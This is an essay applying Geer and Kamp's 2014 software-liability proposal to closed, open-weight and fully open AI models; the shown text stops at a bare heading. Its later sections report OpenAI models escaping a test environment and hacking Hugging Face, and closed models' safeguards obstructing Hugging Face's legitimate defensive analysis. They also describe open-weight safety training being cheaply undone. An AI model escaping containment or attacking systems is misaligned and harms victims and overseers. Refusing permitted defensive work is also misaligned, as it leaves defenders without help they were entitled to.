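# Dan Geer's proposal that software makers disclose their code or accept liability, and what it means for open and closed AI models

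## What Geer and Kamp proposed

In August 2014, the American security analyst Dan Geer proposed a new rule for software liability, the area of law that settles who pays when a program causes harm. It was one of ten policy proposals in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (2014), his keynote address at the Black Hat computer-security conference in Las Vegas. Under the rule, a software maker could give each customer the complete source code (the human-readable text from which programmers build a program) and permission to switch off any part of it. The maker would then owe at most a refund if the program did damage. A maker that kept its code private would have to pay for the damage. Geer had drafted the rule with the Danish programmer Poul-Henning Kamp and called it a "strawman", a rough version for others to criticize.

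The rule concerns ordinary software, but AI developers also differ in how much they release. An AI model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, but usually not the training data or the full training code. A *fully open model* comes with its weights, training code and training data. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own service or selected partners. Geer's phrase "complete and buildable source code" does not exactly describe any of these.

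### The legal background

A person harmed by a product can usually sue on one of two grounds. For negligence, they must show that the maker caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability makes producers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, and it is often strict, meaning that the injured person must prove the defect but not carelessness. *What You Ship Might Sue You* (Pusey, 2025) applies the same distinction to software, where a claim can argue that the developer fell short of a reasonable standard of care or that the software was a defective product.

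Software makers have mostly escaped both, largely through their licences. The computer-security scholar Dorothy Denning argued in *Towards More Secure Software* (2015) that licence terms and the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind US sales law, leave customers with no effective way to sue even a negligent vendor. Kamp made the same point more rudely in a 2021 column for ACM Queue, a magazine for working programmers. Extortionists had just used a hole in one obscure product to disable the computers of more than 200 companies, and Kamp predicted that the companies' lawyers would find the vendor liable only for replacing an unreadable CD.

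Open-source software, whose licences let anyone read, change and share the code, comes with similar disclaimers for a different reason. According to a post on the Hansen Partnership blog, volunteers who give code away could not sustain an open-ended duty to fix other people's problems. Choi (2025) adds in *Tainted Source Code* that it is hard to sue anyone anyway, because the work is free, scattered and often anonymous.

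Geer told the Black Hat audience that religion and software were the only two products outside product liability. This was roughly accurate for software that people installed on general-purpose computers in 2014, but as a general claim it was an exaggeration even then. In 2011, the engineer Jack Ganssle had pointed out in *Software Liability Laws* that product liability law already existed and that the code inside a physical device is part of the device. Pusey reports that US courts may now treat software as a product, and cites a 2024 suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

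### From a magazine column to a keynote

The clauses predate the keynote and first appeared under Kamp's name alone, in a September 2011 ACM Queue column titled "The Software Industry IS the Problem". Kamp had been a main developer of FreeBSD, a free operating system, for more than a decade, and then wrote Varnish, a program that speeds up websites. In *An Interesting Software Liability Proposal*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2011) quoted the clauses that month and called them "worth thinking about", and readers left about sixty comments.

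Geer, who became involved later, was chief information security officer at In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm that, according to SFLC.in's *Dan Geer on cyber-security policy*, backs technology for the Central Intelligence Agency. He stressed that he was speaking only for himself. The idea returned in 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read sensitive data. In *Inviting More Heartbleed*, a joint article for the July–August issue of IEEE Security & Privacy, Geer and Kamp (2014) promised "a simple proposal on doing something different". On 21 July, in *Havarirapport*, a slide talk on the same flaw, Kamp (2014) reduced the rule to a few lines. A maker who withheld the source would be "liable for the Heartbleed your software causes". The keynote followed on 6 August.

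### The clauses

**Clause 0** leaves intentional harm to the criminal courts. The rest of the rule covers damage that nobody meant to cause, and Geer's examples are sloppy coding, insufficient testing, cost cutting, incomplete documentation and incompetence. Ganssle had objected that "intentional" is hard to define, because a team that chooses a bad development process has made a deliberate choice, like a doctor who ignores years of medical advances. Geer's list places such failures under the civil rule, even when the cost cutting behind them is deliberate.

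**Clause 1** lets a software maker limit its liability by delivering complete, buildable source code with a licence that permits "disabling any functionality or code the licensee decides". The licensee is the person or firm that receives the software under the licence. The maker then owes at most a refund of the "price paid", in the words of Kamp's slides, and owes nothing if the software was free of charge.

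"Buildable" means that the customer can turn the code into a working program, which also requires the right tools and libraries. Elsewhere in the keynote, Geer says that makers of cheap home routers can no longer rebuild the software they have already shipped. He also wants a bill of materials, a list of which components came from whom, which he compares to the ingredients list on a food packet. The passage that Schneier quoted in 2011 does not mention one.

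To escape liability under Clause 1, a maker has to deliver its code to its licensees, but it does not have to publish it. People often shorten the clause to "open-source your code and escape liability", which misses this distinction. The maker keeps all its other copyrights, and its licence may contain any further restriction, including confidentiality. A bank could receive the full source of its accounting system under a promise of secrecy, and the vendor would still be safe from liability. Where Geer does want publication, he uses different words, as in his proposal that a company that abandons a code base must see it "open sourced".

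Read strictly, Clause 1 would also leave Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, unprotected. Mike Scott, a commenter on Schneier's post, noticed that someone who installs Ubuntu does not receive the source code, though anyone can get it from a server. Geer thought open-source software "obviously covered", so he would presumably accept an offer of the source as enough, but the clause as drafted does not provide for that.

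The permission is also narrower than an open-source licence. Geer says he and Kamp chose the word "disabling" carefully, so that customers may remove parts they distrust but may not change how the rest works. Several of Schneier's readers objected that if the bug is in the code that handles network traffic, a customer who may only disable code has to take the program off the network, which may make it useless. Another reader asked about devices that run only software carrying the manufacturer's digital signature. Geer's proposal leaves such locks in place, so a customer could build a trimmed version that the device won't run. A serious draft would have to address that problem.

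Under **Clause 2**, a maker who does not take the disclosure option is liable for "whatever damage your software causes when it is used normally". Geer leaves legislatures and courts to define normal use, but gives the example of plugging in a USB key from a long-standing supplier's salesperson and copying new product documentation from it. Doing so should never enrol your computer in a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), send your credit card number abroad or copy your design documents to the supplier. If it does, Geer says, the operating system "is defective".

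So in this example the maker of the operating system pays, not the supplier whose USB key did the damage. One of Schneier's readers objected that nobody sues a car maker when a thief forces the lock. Geer's example suggests he would question the quality of the lock and reply that an operating system should be able to copy documents from a USB key safely, whatever else is on the key.

The word "whatever" in Clause 2 raises a harder problem. Geer and Kamp describe the clause as normal product liability, the same as for cars, blenders, chainsaws and hot coffee. James Grimmelmann replied under Schneier's post that it is not normal product liability at all. US law makes the blender company pay only if the blender was defective, which for a design usually means that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. Clause 2 has no such condition, so taken literally it is far harsher than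 the law Geer and Kamp compare it to. Kamp's own slides give an idea of how harsh. He estimates that Windows has 22,500 bugs. He also describes the Space Shuttle's software, which got down to about one error per version with 260 full-time staff and $35 million a year, for a program less than a hundredth the size of Windows.

The comparison with blenders and the word "defective" in the USB example suggest that Geer and Kamp meant the milder rule. Under that rule, a court would have to decide which flaws count as defects, and the clauses contain no guidance on this.

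The proposal also sets no cap on damages. Another of Schneier's readers asked how much the maker of a $10 media player would owe if it cost a bank $250,000. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, observes that US proposals still focus on when a developer should be liable and rarely address what should happen once it is. Geer left that question, too, to legislatures and courts.

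Because most commercial software of the day would have fallen under Clause 2, Geer allowed companies up to five years to improve their code or move to Clause 1. Open-source projects would have to be clear about how much care they had taken, and keep both their source code and their build environments (the tools and settings needed to rebuild a program) available indefinitely. Geer mentions the duty to keep these available only for the open-source community and does not put it in the clauses. A commercial maker relying on Clause 1 would seem to need something similar, because code that can be built on the day of delivery may not be buildable ten years later.

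### The argument for a choice

Geer starts from a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, who argued that you cannot fully trust code you did not write yourself. The same is true of houses, Geer says, and yet people sleep soundly in houses built by strangers. They can do so because builders have faced consequences for bad work for more than 3,700 years. (Under the Code of Hammurabi the consequence was death.) Software has no such "or else". From there the case runs roughly as follows:

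1. Users cannot see whether their software puts them at risk, because they do not have the code.
2. When it harms them they cannot recover their losses, because the maker has disclaimed them.
3. Curing either problem would be enough. Users who can inspect and disable code can protect themselves, and makers who have to pay for damage will write better code.
4. Makers should therefore have to cure one of the two, and may pick which.

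Elsewhere in the keynote, Geer proposes a similar choice for internet providers. They could inspect what they carry and charge by content, but would then be responsible for harmful content, or they could carry everything without inspecting it and enjoy legal protection. "They do not get both," he says. The appeal of both proposals is that the government need not decide which business model is best. It only has to stop companies from combining the profitable part of one model with the legal protection of the other.

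The claim that users could not inspect their software and had no recourse was broadly true of packaged software in 2014. The argument rests mainly on the idea that either remedy, liability or access to source code, would be enough. Liability compensates people after the event whether or not they understand software. Source code helps only those who can use it or find someone to use it for them, and it does nothing for third parties harmed by software they neither made, received nor used. Geer does not claim that the two remedies are equal. He and Kamp "prefer self-protection (and fast recovery)", and he concedes that others may see it differently.

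### Early objections

Most of the early critics attacked the idea that users could protect themselves if they had the source code. Ganssle called Clause 1 naive because most users could not read source code, and even engineers have neither the time nor the tools to check the millions of lines around them. He compared them to a patient who has a mass spectrometer and the formula for a blood-pressure drug but still could not test the pills. He then imagined a hybrid car whose brakes fail because of a software error, killing five people, and asked whether the manufacturer would owe only the price of the car if it had included a disk of source code.

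Geer partly answers this objection. He knew that most customers would never look at the code, and he states outright that the maker is protected as long as the customer has *received* it. It is enough that somebody can look. One of Schneier's readers imagined people taking their programs to a specialist for a check-up, as they do with cars. That is a fair reply for a company with a security budget. It does not help with the brakes, since passengers are very unlikely to commission an audit and the clauses make no exception for physical injury.

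The most damaging evidence against the idea that people check open code comes from Kamp. In one of the Heartbleed slides, he asks whether many readers really do find the bugs in open code, and answers yes for the DES encryption standard and the Space Shuttle, but no for the login system Kerberos and for OpenSSL. DES took about 2,000 lines of code. OpenSSL had 600,000, and according to Kamp it received about $1 million a year, mostly for adding features, compared with $2,000 for cleaning up. Denning concluded, as Kamp did not, that exempting readable code from liability does nothing to make it safer, because Heartbleed sat in code that anyone could read. Denning would instead exempt the volunteers who write open-source software and put liability on any company that builds it into a product or sells services around it, whether or not the customer gets the source.

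Wheeler (2014) criticised clause 2 in *Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond*, a post to oss-security, a mailing list for people who work on open-source security. Writing in October 2014, after another serious flaw called Shellshock, he quoted Geer's clauses and said he was sceptical of them. Liability needs broad agreement on which flaws are unacceptable, he wrote, and "without that, liability is just a system for enriching lawyers". He also argued that standards for how to write software tend to fall behind practice, and that nobody knows how to guarantee in advance that a finished program will meet a product standard.

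The same day, another list member, Solar Designer (2014), raised a worry in *liability* about software liability in general that fits Clause 2 rather well. A vendor that could no longer disclaim liability might instead redefine a flaw as intended behavior, for instance by documenting that its mail program runs any code an email contains and that the user has agreed to this. A court applying Clause 2 would then have to decide whether opening that email was normal use. Geer's decision to leave the meaning of "used normally" to the courts looks sensible here. As a reader of Schneier's post noted, juries regularly settle such questions, and the manufacturer's own description is only one piece of evidence.

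Wheeler's point is the stronger of the two, and it shows both what is clever and what is weak about the rule. To decide a case under Clause 1, a court only has to check whether the customer received the source and the permission. It never has to judge how bad the code was. Clause 2, read literally, doesn't require that judgment either, because all damage counts. Courts would have to judge the code only if Clause 2 were softened into ordinary product liability, which it almost certainly would have to be.

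### Dempsey's alternative

Later US proposals addressed that question directly. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024), in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, explain that the Biden administration's plans rested on a standard of care, which sets how careful a developer must be, and a safe harbour, which protects a developer from some liability if it meets stated conditions. In his January 2024 paper *Standards for Software Liability*, Jim Dempsey tried to work out what each should require. He argues that one has to ask "How buggy is too buggy?" whatever branch of law one starts from.

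The answer combines a floor with a safe harbour. The floor is a minimum standard for the product: a list of well-known flaws that no software should ship with, drawn from the common weaknesses that the research organisation MITRE tracks for the US government. A maker whose product has one of these flaws is liable, however good its procedures were. For other flaws, the safe harbour protects a maker that followed a sound development process. In *On Software Liabilities*, Schneier sorts the flaws under this approach into easy ones that the vendor should have found, hard ones that it could not reasonably have found, and a middle group that courts can handle, as they already do with cars and buildings.

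Clause 1 is also a safe harbour, but its conditions are different. Geer would protect even a careless maker if it gives the customer information and control. Dempsey requires the maker to be careful but lets it keep its code secret. His version is plainly better for the patient with the pills or the driver with the bad brakes, because they don't have to do anything. But someone must write the list and keep it current, which Wheeler doubted anyone could do. A reader of Schneier's post also pointed out that developers can understand a type of bug perfectly well and still miss instances of it, so a list of known flaws doesn't ensure that they are found. In an undated article in The Record, Dempsey acknowledged continuing disagreement over "how to define a reasonably secure software product".

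### What Geer and Kamp said later

In December 2016 an interviewer for the Internet Society's *Dan Geer Revisits 2014 BlackHat Recommendations* (2016) asked Geer what had come of the ten proposals. He said they had led to no law, no money and no new organisation, only a wider recognition that "we really have to do something substantial". The interviewer did not ask about the source-code clauses, but one of Geer's answers is hard to reconcile with them. Attackers had recently hijacked large numbers of internet-connected cameras to flood other people's systems with traffic, and Geer said that consumers are in no position to stop the things they own from becoming weapons. Under the clauses, however, a camera maker could escape liability by shipping its source code to the people who buy the cameras.

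Kamp's 2021 column again called for "real product liability for software" and referred readers to the 2011 article, but did not repeat the disclosure option. It also called for professional liability. Kamp noted that Danish law regulates 129 occupations, including plumbing and cattle insemination, but none in computing, and argued that people who install and run critical systems should have to prove their training and carry insurance.

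Geer was also still raising the subject shortly after the 2024 US election. In The Cipher Brief's interview *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*, he complained that every page of every software licence still amounts to "It's not our fault", and said that this "cannot stand". Asked what he was writing next, he described an essay on how "we no longer have source code, but rather, we have source data".

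## What would count as source code for an AI model

Geer's phrase "source data" points to the difficulty of defining source code for an AI model. A compiler turns an ordinary program's source code into something a computer can run, so someone who has the code has nearly everything that determines what the program will do. AI developers write code too, but much of it only specifies how to train the model. The trained model's abilities depend mostly on the data and the resulting weights.

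Clause 1 therefore needs some translation before anyone could apply it to a model. It contains four tests:

1. The maker has to deliver the material to the customer.
2. The source has to be complete.
3. The customer has to be able to build a working copy from it.
4. The licence has to let the customer disable any part.

Most open-weight models would fail the completeness and buildability tests. A closed model could pass all four tests and stay closed if its developer gave everything to one customer in confidence.

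### Which parts of a model are source

*Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides an AI system into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. They argue that each can be open to a different degree, and that the analogy with open-source software misleads lawmakers because the openness of software depends almost entirely on one component, its source code.

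Some of the eight are easy to sort under Clause 1. The code that trains the model and the code that runs it are source code in the ordinary sense. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of whatever the user types, is in effect source code too. People write it by hand, it changes what the model does, and it is easy to disclose. Anthropic and xAI publish theirs, according to Nobel and colleagues, while OpenAI and Google do not. One line can matter a good deal. Within days of xAI instructing its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". A customer who could read and delete that line would have had the kind of control that Clause 1 is meant to provide.

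Computing power looks more like a tool than an ingredient, and Geer never asked software makers to supply the computer on which a customer compiles the code. A developer can't deliver human labour, but it could deliver the ratings and corrections that its workers produced, since these are data. The weights correspond to the compiled program because they are the output of training.

The case for treating training data as source is that it goes into the build and changing it changes the product. But Nobel and colleagues point out that developers often use smaller models to filter and rank their data, and that many of those models are closed. A maker who delivered only the raw data would also have to deliver the filtering models, or the customer could not repeat the whole process. Delivering the filtered data would avoid that problem, but the customer could not see what the filters had removed.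 Geer's bill of materials would at least have to list the filters.

### Released weights and compiled freeware

In March 2024, Public Knowledge, a US technology policy advocacy group, responded to a federal agency's request for views on open-weight models. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) wrote that releasing weights alone is closer to "releasing compiled software as freeware" than to open source. Freeware is free to download and use, but its maker keeps the source code private. For real openness, they wanted a description of the model's design, the code for every stage from preparing the data to running the model, and, "perhaps most importantly", the datasets or at least detailed information about them.

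The comparison with freeware fits Clause 1 closely. Freeware comes without source code, so its maker owes damages under Clause 2 even though it charged nothing. An open-weight developer would be in the same position. Geer may not have intended this, since in the keynote he sums up product liability as a duty on those who "make money selling something". But the clauses contain no exception for software given away for free.

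Comparing open weights to a compiled program understates how much users can change a model. A compiled program is awkward to alter, but people who have a model's weights can train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats this as the main reason access to weights matters. Fine-tuning gives customers more power in some ways than Clause 1 demands, but it doesn't tell them what went into the model.

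Nobel and colleagues surveyed what the developers of leading models disclose. Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 1 all come with weights and the code to run them, but their training data and training code are private. Nvidia has published the training code for Nemotron-4 340B and part of the data, so that release is also not complete source. These six models from 2024 and 2025 are a small and ageing sample, though developers would have to change their habits sharply to reverse the pattern.

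Licence terms hardly matter under clause 1, although they cause much of the dispute over the word "open". Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence, and it forbids a list of uses. Those terms disqualify Llama as open source in the usual sense, but clause 1 would allow them because it permits any restriction that leaves users free to disable parts of the software. Llama fails clause 1 because it comes without its training data and training code.

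Developers keep data private for both competitive and legal reasons. Mistral, a French AI company, cited the "highly competitive nature of the field" when users asked about one of its models. Nobel and colleagues describe OpenAI, which faces a series of copyright suits, as the standard example of what can happen when datasets become visible. A developer that disclosed its data to avoid liability for damage might give evidence to people suing it for copyright infringement.

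### The dispute over training data

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, had to decide whether "open-source AI" requires developers to release their training data. Its board approved version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The organisation's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* summarises the definition as requiring a developer to provide the weights, the code that built and trained the system, the code that created the dataset, and the complete training data. If the developer cannot distribute the data, it can instead provide information detailed enough for others to reproduce the data.

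Under this exception, a developer that described its data without delivering it could meet the Open Source Initiative's definition and still fail Clause 1. The Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* describes a draft that required enough detail for a skilled person to "recreate a substantially equivalent system using the same or similar data". The Initiative compared this to disclosing all the ingredients of a dish, where the cook bought them and how to prepare them. Geer similarly compared his bill of materials to an ingredients list, but he wanted that list as well as the source code.

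The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* defends the compromise by arguing that open-source AI would occupy a tiny niche if the definition required developers to share all their training data. Some data cannot lawfully be shared. Nobel and colleagues mention an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open training dataset, and no definition could sensibly require a developer to pass those on. The same case also supports the critics, because outsiders could examine that dataset only if they had access to it.

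A year after the definition appeared, FOSS Force (2025) reported that Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, two prominent figures in open source, were still unconvinced. It listed the lack of a requirement for open data among the main complaints. In a discussion on the Initiative's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, one participant doubted that anyone could recreate an equivalent system without the data, and suggested that the real test would be for some organisation to do it. That is also the right test of whether a model is "buildable". Another thread, *Welcome diverse approaches to training data*, proposed describing a model as the output of source code applied to "source data". Geer uses the same expression, though nothing indicates that either took it from the other.

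Other critics complain that the definition is too strict. Joomla Community Magazine, covering a 2026 conference, noted that no major commercial release met it and reported that the Initiative planned to revise it by the last quarter of 2026. The Initiative held a first meeting on the definition's future in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October. When the Initiative published *ATO 2026* (2026) on 1 December, its website still listed version 1.0.

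### Rebuilding a model

Özcan and colleagues point out that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data. Users who have both still need the computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, which is a word or part of one. A mid-sized model with 30 billion weights, trained on 6 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 10^24 operations. On data-centre chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second, this would take roughly 750,000 chip-hours and cost $1.5 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The estimate leaves out failed runs, staff and later rounds of training, and the largest models cost far more.

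A bank could afford to rebuild a model from its source, but a dental practice could not. The same practice could have compiled OpenSSL on an old laptop. Clause 1 doesn't limit what a build may cost, and Geer's proposal protects a maker even if the customer never opens the source. A court would therefore probably accept a model that somebody with enough money could rebuild, even though most customers could not afford to do so.

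A rebuild would also be unlikely to produce the same model. Training normally starts from random numbers and splits the arithmetic across many chips, where tiny differences in rounding and order accumulate. Unless the maker records these details and holds them constant, two runs on the same data will end with different weights and perhaps different faults.

With ordinary software, programmers can arrange *reproducible builds*, in which everyone who compiles the same code gets an identical file. Customers can then check that the source they received is the source of the program they are running. If an AI developer left a damaging document out of the data it delivered, a customer who rebuilt the model and noticed a difference could not easily tell whether it came from the omission or from ordinary variation between training runs. The Initiative says its definition enables full reproducibility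 but does not require it.

Geer's demand that open-source projects keep their build environments available indefinitely would be hard to meet as well. Nobel and colleagues note that developers who use Nvidia's market-leading chips must in practice also use CUDA, Nvidia's own programming interface. A developer can record which version of CUDA it used, but it cannot promise that Nvidia will still support that version, or sell suitable chips, in ten years.

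### Finding and disabling a capability

The licence for an open-weight model usually permits more than Clause 1 requires, but that permission helps only people who can make use of it. Kamp recognised this in 2011 when he told makers, in the explanation that Schneier quoted, to let users remove unwanted parts "and make it practical for them to do so". By 2014 the wording only required makers to make removal "possible".

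A customer can disable the parts around a model, for example by deleting a line of the system prompt or cutting the model's connection to the web. But the weights are not divided into functions. A model uses largely the same weights to translate a letter as to write malicious software, so there is no separate block of code to remove.

A customer could put a filter in front of the model, but the model would still have the capability. Fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests may not remove it either. People who download open weights can cheaply undo the developer's own safety training, which suggests that the underlying ability survived it, and a customer's fine-tuning may be just as easy to undo. Fine-tuning can also have side effects. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often failed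 to detect the change. A more thorough remedy is to train a new model without the relevant data, which requires the full dataset and enough money to repeat the training. Even then, the new model might develop the capability by combining information from the remaining data.

Geer's distinction between disabling code and modifying it does not hold for model weights, because disabling something inside them requires changing them. A licence that allowed disabling but forbade modification would let the customer only put a filter on the model or switch it off entirely.

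Inspecting weights also differs from inspecting source code. Nobel and colleagues cite a November 2025 finding by the security company CrowdStrike about DeepSeek's R1. When a prompt contained terms that are politically sensitive in China, such as "Tibet" or "Uyghurs", the model wrote code with severe security flaws, and the bias appeared to be in the weights. Testers can find such a fault by trying prompts and checking the results. Having the weights helps them rule out a filter in the developer's online service, but it doesn't show them a faulty line they could delete. The training data might at least show where the behavior came from.

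Geer was already beginning to worry about machine-written code in the keynote, where he mentioned web applications of more than two gigabytes, with 20,000 variables, that he thought only a machine could have produced. He said that flaws created by machines might change his analysis, though he could not yet tell in which direction. He later wrote *AI and Secure Code Generation* (2025) with Dave Aitel, a security researcher who had joined OpenAI the year before. They argue that once AI systems rewrite their own code and decide which threats matter, people will face security decisions whose reasoning is "fundamentally inaccessible" to them.

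Aitel and Geer's article concerns software that AI writes, not the weights of the AI itself, and it does not return to the 2014 clauses. They expect AI to be good at finding flaws in open-source libraries. That would make Clause 1 more useful, since customers who cannot read source code could have a model read it. They also call for records of the models, prompts and datasets behind AI-written software, similar to a bill of materials. Such records would tell customers where the software came from, but would not by themselves give them the power to understand it and cut pieces out, which Clause 1 offered in 2014.

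### Four cases

The table applies the tests to the main ways of supplying a model.

| Case | Delivered? | Complete? | Buildable? | Can the customer disable parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model reached over the internet | No | No | No | Only through settings the service offers |
| Open-weight model | Weights and running code | Usually not | No | Usually permitted, but hard inside the weights |
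| Fully open model | Yes | Yes, if all the data is there | Yes, with enough computing power | As for open weights, and by retraining without chosen data |
| Closed model given to one customer in confidence | Yes, to that customer | Yes, if the contract covers everything | Yes, with enough computing power | Yes, if the licence allows it, with the same practical limits |

A closed model that customers reach over the internet fails Clause 1 because they receive only its answers. It would fall under Clause 2, and so would many products built on it. Nobel and colleagues observe that an open-source application inherits the limits of the closed model it relies on. A small firm selling a legal-research tool built on a closed model could disclose all its own code and still fail Clause 1, because it does not have the model's source.

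A fully open model comes closest to what Geer had in mind, and if it is free, its maker would owe nothing. But the release has to include the training data. A developer that used the Open Source Initiative's exception to describe some of its data instead of releasing it would risk failing Geer's requirement that the source code be "complete".

A developer would meet Clause 1, as Geer and Kamp wrote it, by giving a bank the data, training code, weights and system prompts of a closed model, under a strict promise of secrecy and with permission to disable any part of it. The bank could hire people to search the data and could perhaps afford to rebuild the model, but nobody else would learn anything about it. If the developer also sold access to the same model over the internet, it would presumably owe the bank a refund at most and its other customers full damages. But the clause limits "your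 liability" without specifying to whom, so the developer's lawyers might try to argue that delivery to one bank was enough to limit its liability to every customer.

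## Whether openness should excuse a developer from liability

Clause 1 excuses a developer because its customers can protect themselves. This reasoning works best when the party that has the source is also the one that gets hurt. Suppose an insurer installs a fully open model to sort its claims, and the model deletes a week's worth of them. Limiting the insurer to a refund is harsh but defensible, because it could have tested the model, searched its training data or refused it permission to delete anything.

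Even so, companies that have the source often do little with it. Choi cites an audit of 1,067 codebases by the software firm Synopsys, which found open-source components in 96% of them, high-risk vulnerabilities in 74%, and vulnerabilities more than ten years old in 14%. Anyone could have read and fixed the open code in those products, and Geer would presumably say that the owners had the chance to do so.

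### The person who received nothing

An open model can harm people who never used it. Suppose someone downloads one and uses it to break into a hospital's computers. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall a release. The hospital never received the model, agreed to no licence and can't disable anything on the attacker's machine. Clause 1 of Geer's proposal would limit the developer's liability to a refund, which is zero for a free download and would go to the buyer, not the hospital, if the model had been sold.

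A licence normally binds only the people who accept it, so the disclaimers Geer complained about would not stop the hospital from suing. Clause 1 would be a law, and read literally it would stop the hospital. Geer and Kamp probably didn't intend this, since they were writing about makers and licensees. The obvious fix is to apply the refund limit only to licensees' claims. But an open developer would then still face claims from strangers, who could suffer most of the damage in a large cyberattack, and Clause 1 would give developers much less reason to open anything.

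Defenders of open models have a broader version of the self-protection argument, in which the hospital downloads an open model and uses it for defence. Some evidence for this comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards interfered because the analysis involved real attack code. It then switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. The model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days.

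This is good evidence that defenders benefit from having some capable open model, but it is weaker support for Clause 1. The models that attacked Hugging Face were closed, so disclosure of the attacking software played no part in the defense, and the open model was useful for understanding the break-in after it had happened. Hugging Face also employs AI specialists. Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026) quotes a prediction by Julie Merz, a researcher at Anthropic, that within a year criminals would attack "every rural hospital/city council/etc at once" with ransomware. Merz's employer sells closed models, and a forecast on social media proves little. But a liability rule has to account for victims like rural hospitals, which are unlikely to have anyone who can run a model against an intruder.

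### Misuse and "normal use"

Whether the hospital would do better against a closed developer depends on the meaning of "used normally" in Clause 2. In Geer's example of the USB key, the computer's owner does something ordinary and someone else's trick causes the damage. In the hospital's case, the user is the attacker. The developer would argue that breaking into hospitals is not normal use of a language model, just as burglary is not normal use of a crowbar. The hospital would reply that the model wrote code when the attacker asked for it, which is what people buy such models to do.

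The developer's position is stronger if the attacker removed the safeguards first, because the attacker then changed the product. However, liability under US product law often depends on whether the maker could have foreseen the misuse, and any developer in 2026 could foresee this one. But Clause 2's phrase "used normally" sounds narrower than "used foreseeably", and a court that applied it literally would probably side with the developer.

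In that case the hospital gets nothing from either kind of developer, and openness makes no difference. If the court went the other way, a closed developer would owe the full damage and an open one nothing, even though only the closed developer could have watched for the attacker and cut off access. Both results are hard to defend.

Accidents are simpler. Suppose a freight company uses an AI system just as its developer intended, and the system wipes the records of a warehouse the company deals with. That is normal use on any reading, so if the model was closed, the warehouse could recover from the developer under Clause 2. If the model was open, the warehouse would have to sue the freight company and try to prove it was careless.

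Courts have not yet settled what current law requires. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, says there is no precedent on whether a company is negligent if it releases a powerful open-weight model that later enables a large attack. Nobel and colleagues list the defences such a company could try in the United States. Courts there generally refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss. The company could also argue that it did not legally cause the harm, since it had no control over what users did, or that nobody can build safeguards that survive in a system designed for modification. They conclude that the most irreversible kind of release "may carry the least legal risk". Clause 1 would guarantee the protection that companies must now argue for, and would extend it to physical injury, where victims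 currently have a better chance of winning.

### The case for equal treatment

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that liability should not depend on openness. He writes that people have assumed the label "open source" brings immunity, so critics have argued over which models deserve the label. He traces this assumption to charitable immunity, a now discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. Even if a donor means well and does a great deal of good, the ordinary reasons for requiring care still apply.

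Choi's earlier article on open-source software reviews how the law has treated gifts and volunteer work. Under the common law, someone who gives away tainted food is as liable as someone who sells it. Legislatures later gave donors of food and blood some protection, but usually kept them liable for negligence or for gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness. A 1997 US law similarly limits the liability of individual volunteers, but not that of the nonprofits they work for. Choi would treat donated code the same way. Its authors would be liable for gross negligence or for falling below a professional standard, and sites that host code would have their own duties. He would make an exception for publishing academic research, and says the reasoning extends to open-weight models.

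Geer's rule does not depend on charity, however. A vendor that charges millions can use Clause 1 as long as it delivers the source, because the clause excuses vendors on the grounds that customers can then protect themselves. Choi's history therefore doesn't refute Clause 1 in the insurer's case. It matters more in the hospital's case, where the self-protection argument fails and a defender of Clause 1 might instead cite the generosity of giving a model away. That generosity is also easy to exaggerate, since Microsoft and Amazon now make money by selling computing power, tools and security to people who build on open models, as Defense One describes.

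David Atkinson, who reaches a similar view, was until January 2025 a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data as well as its models. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), he proposes holding open and closed developers to the same standards, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. Clause 1 has no such limit, so Meta could use it as easily as a university laboratory could.

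Atkinson expects open developers to plead that they cannot add filters to a model, or delete anything from it, once other people have downloaded it. He answers that the law still applies when it is hard to obey. When a Meta model had memorised a Harry Potter book, he argues, every download probably distributed the book as well, and Meta isn't excused because it can't get the copies back. This argument is persuasive about copyright, privacy and broken contracts, which take up most of his legal argument, because the developer's own conduct may be unlawful in those areas. It settles less about the hospital, where the attacker plainly broke the law and the dispute is about whether the developer did anything wrong by publishing.

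A developer might also argue that publishing a model is speech. Nobel and colleagues think the US Constitution could limit liability for releasing code, data or weights, though they call the law on this unclear. Choi reads the software cases as giving code little protection once running it causes harm, and doubts that a free speech defense would block many claims.

### The case from control

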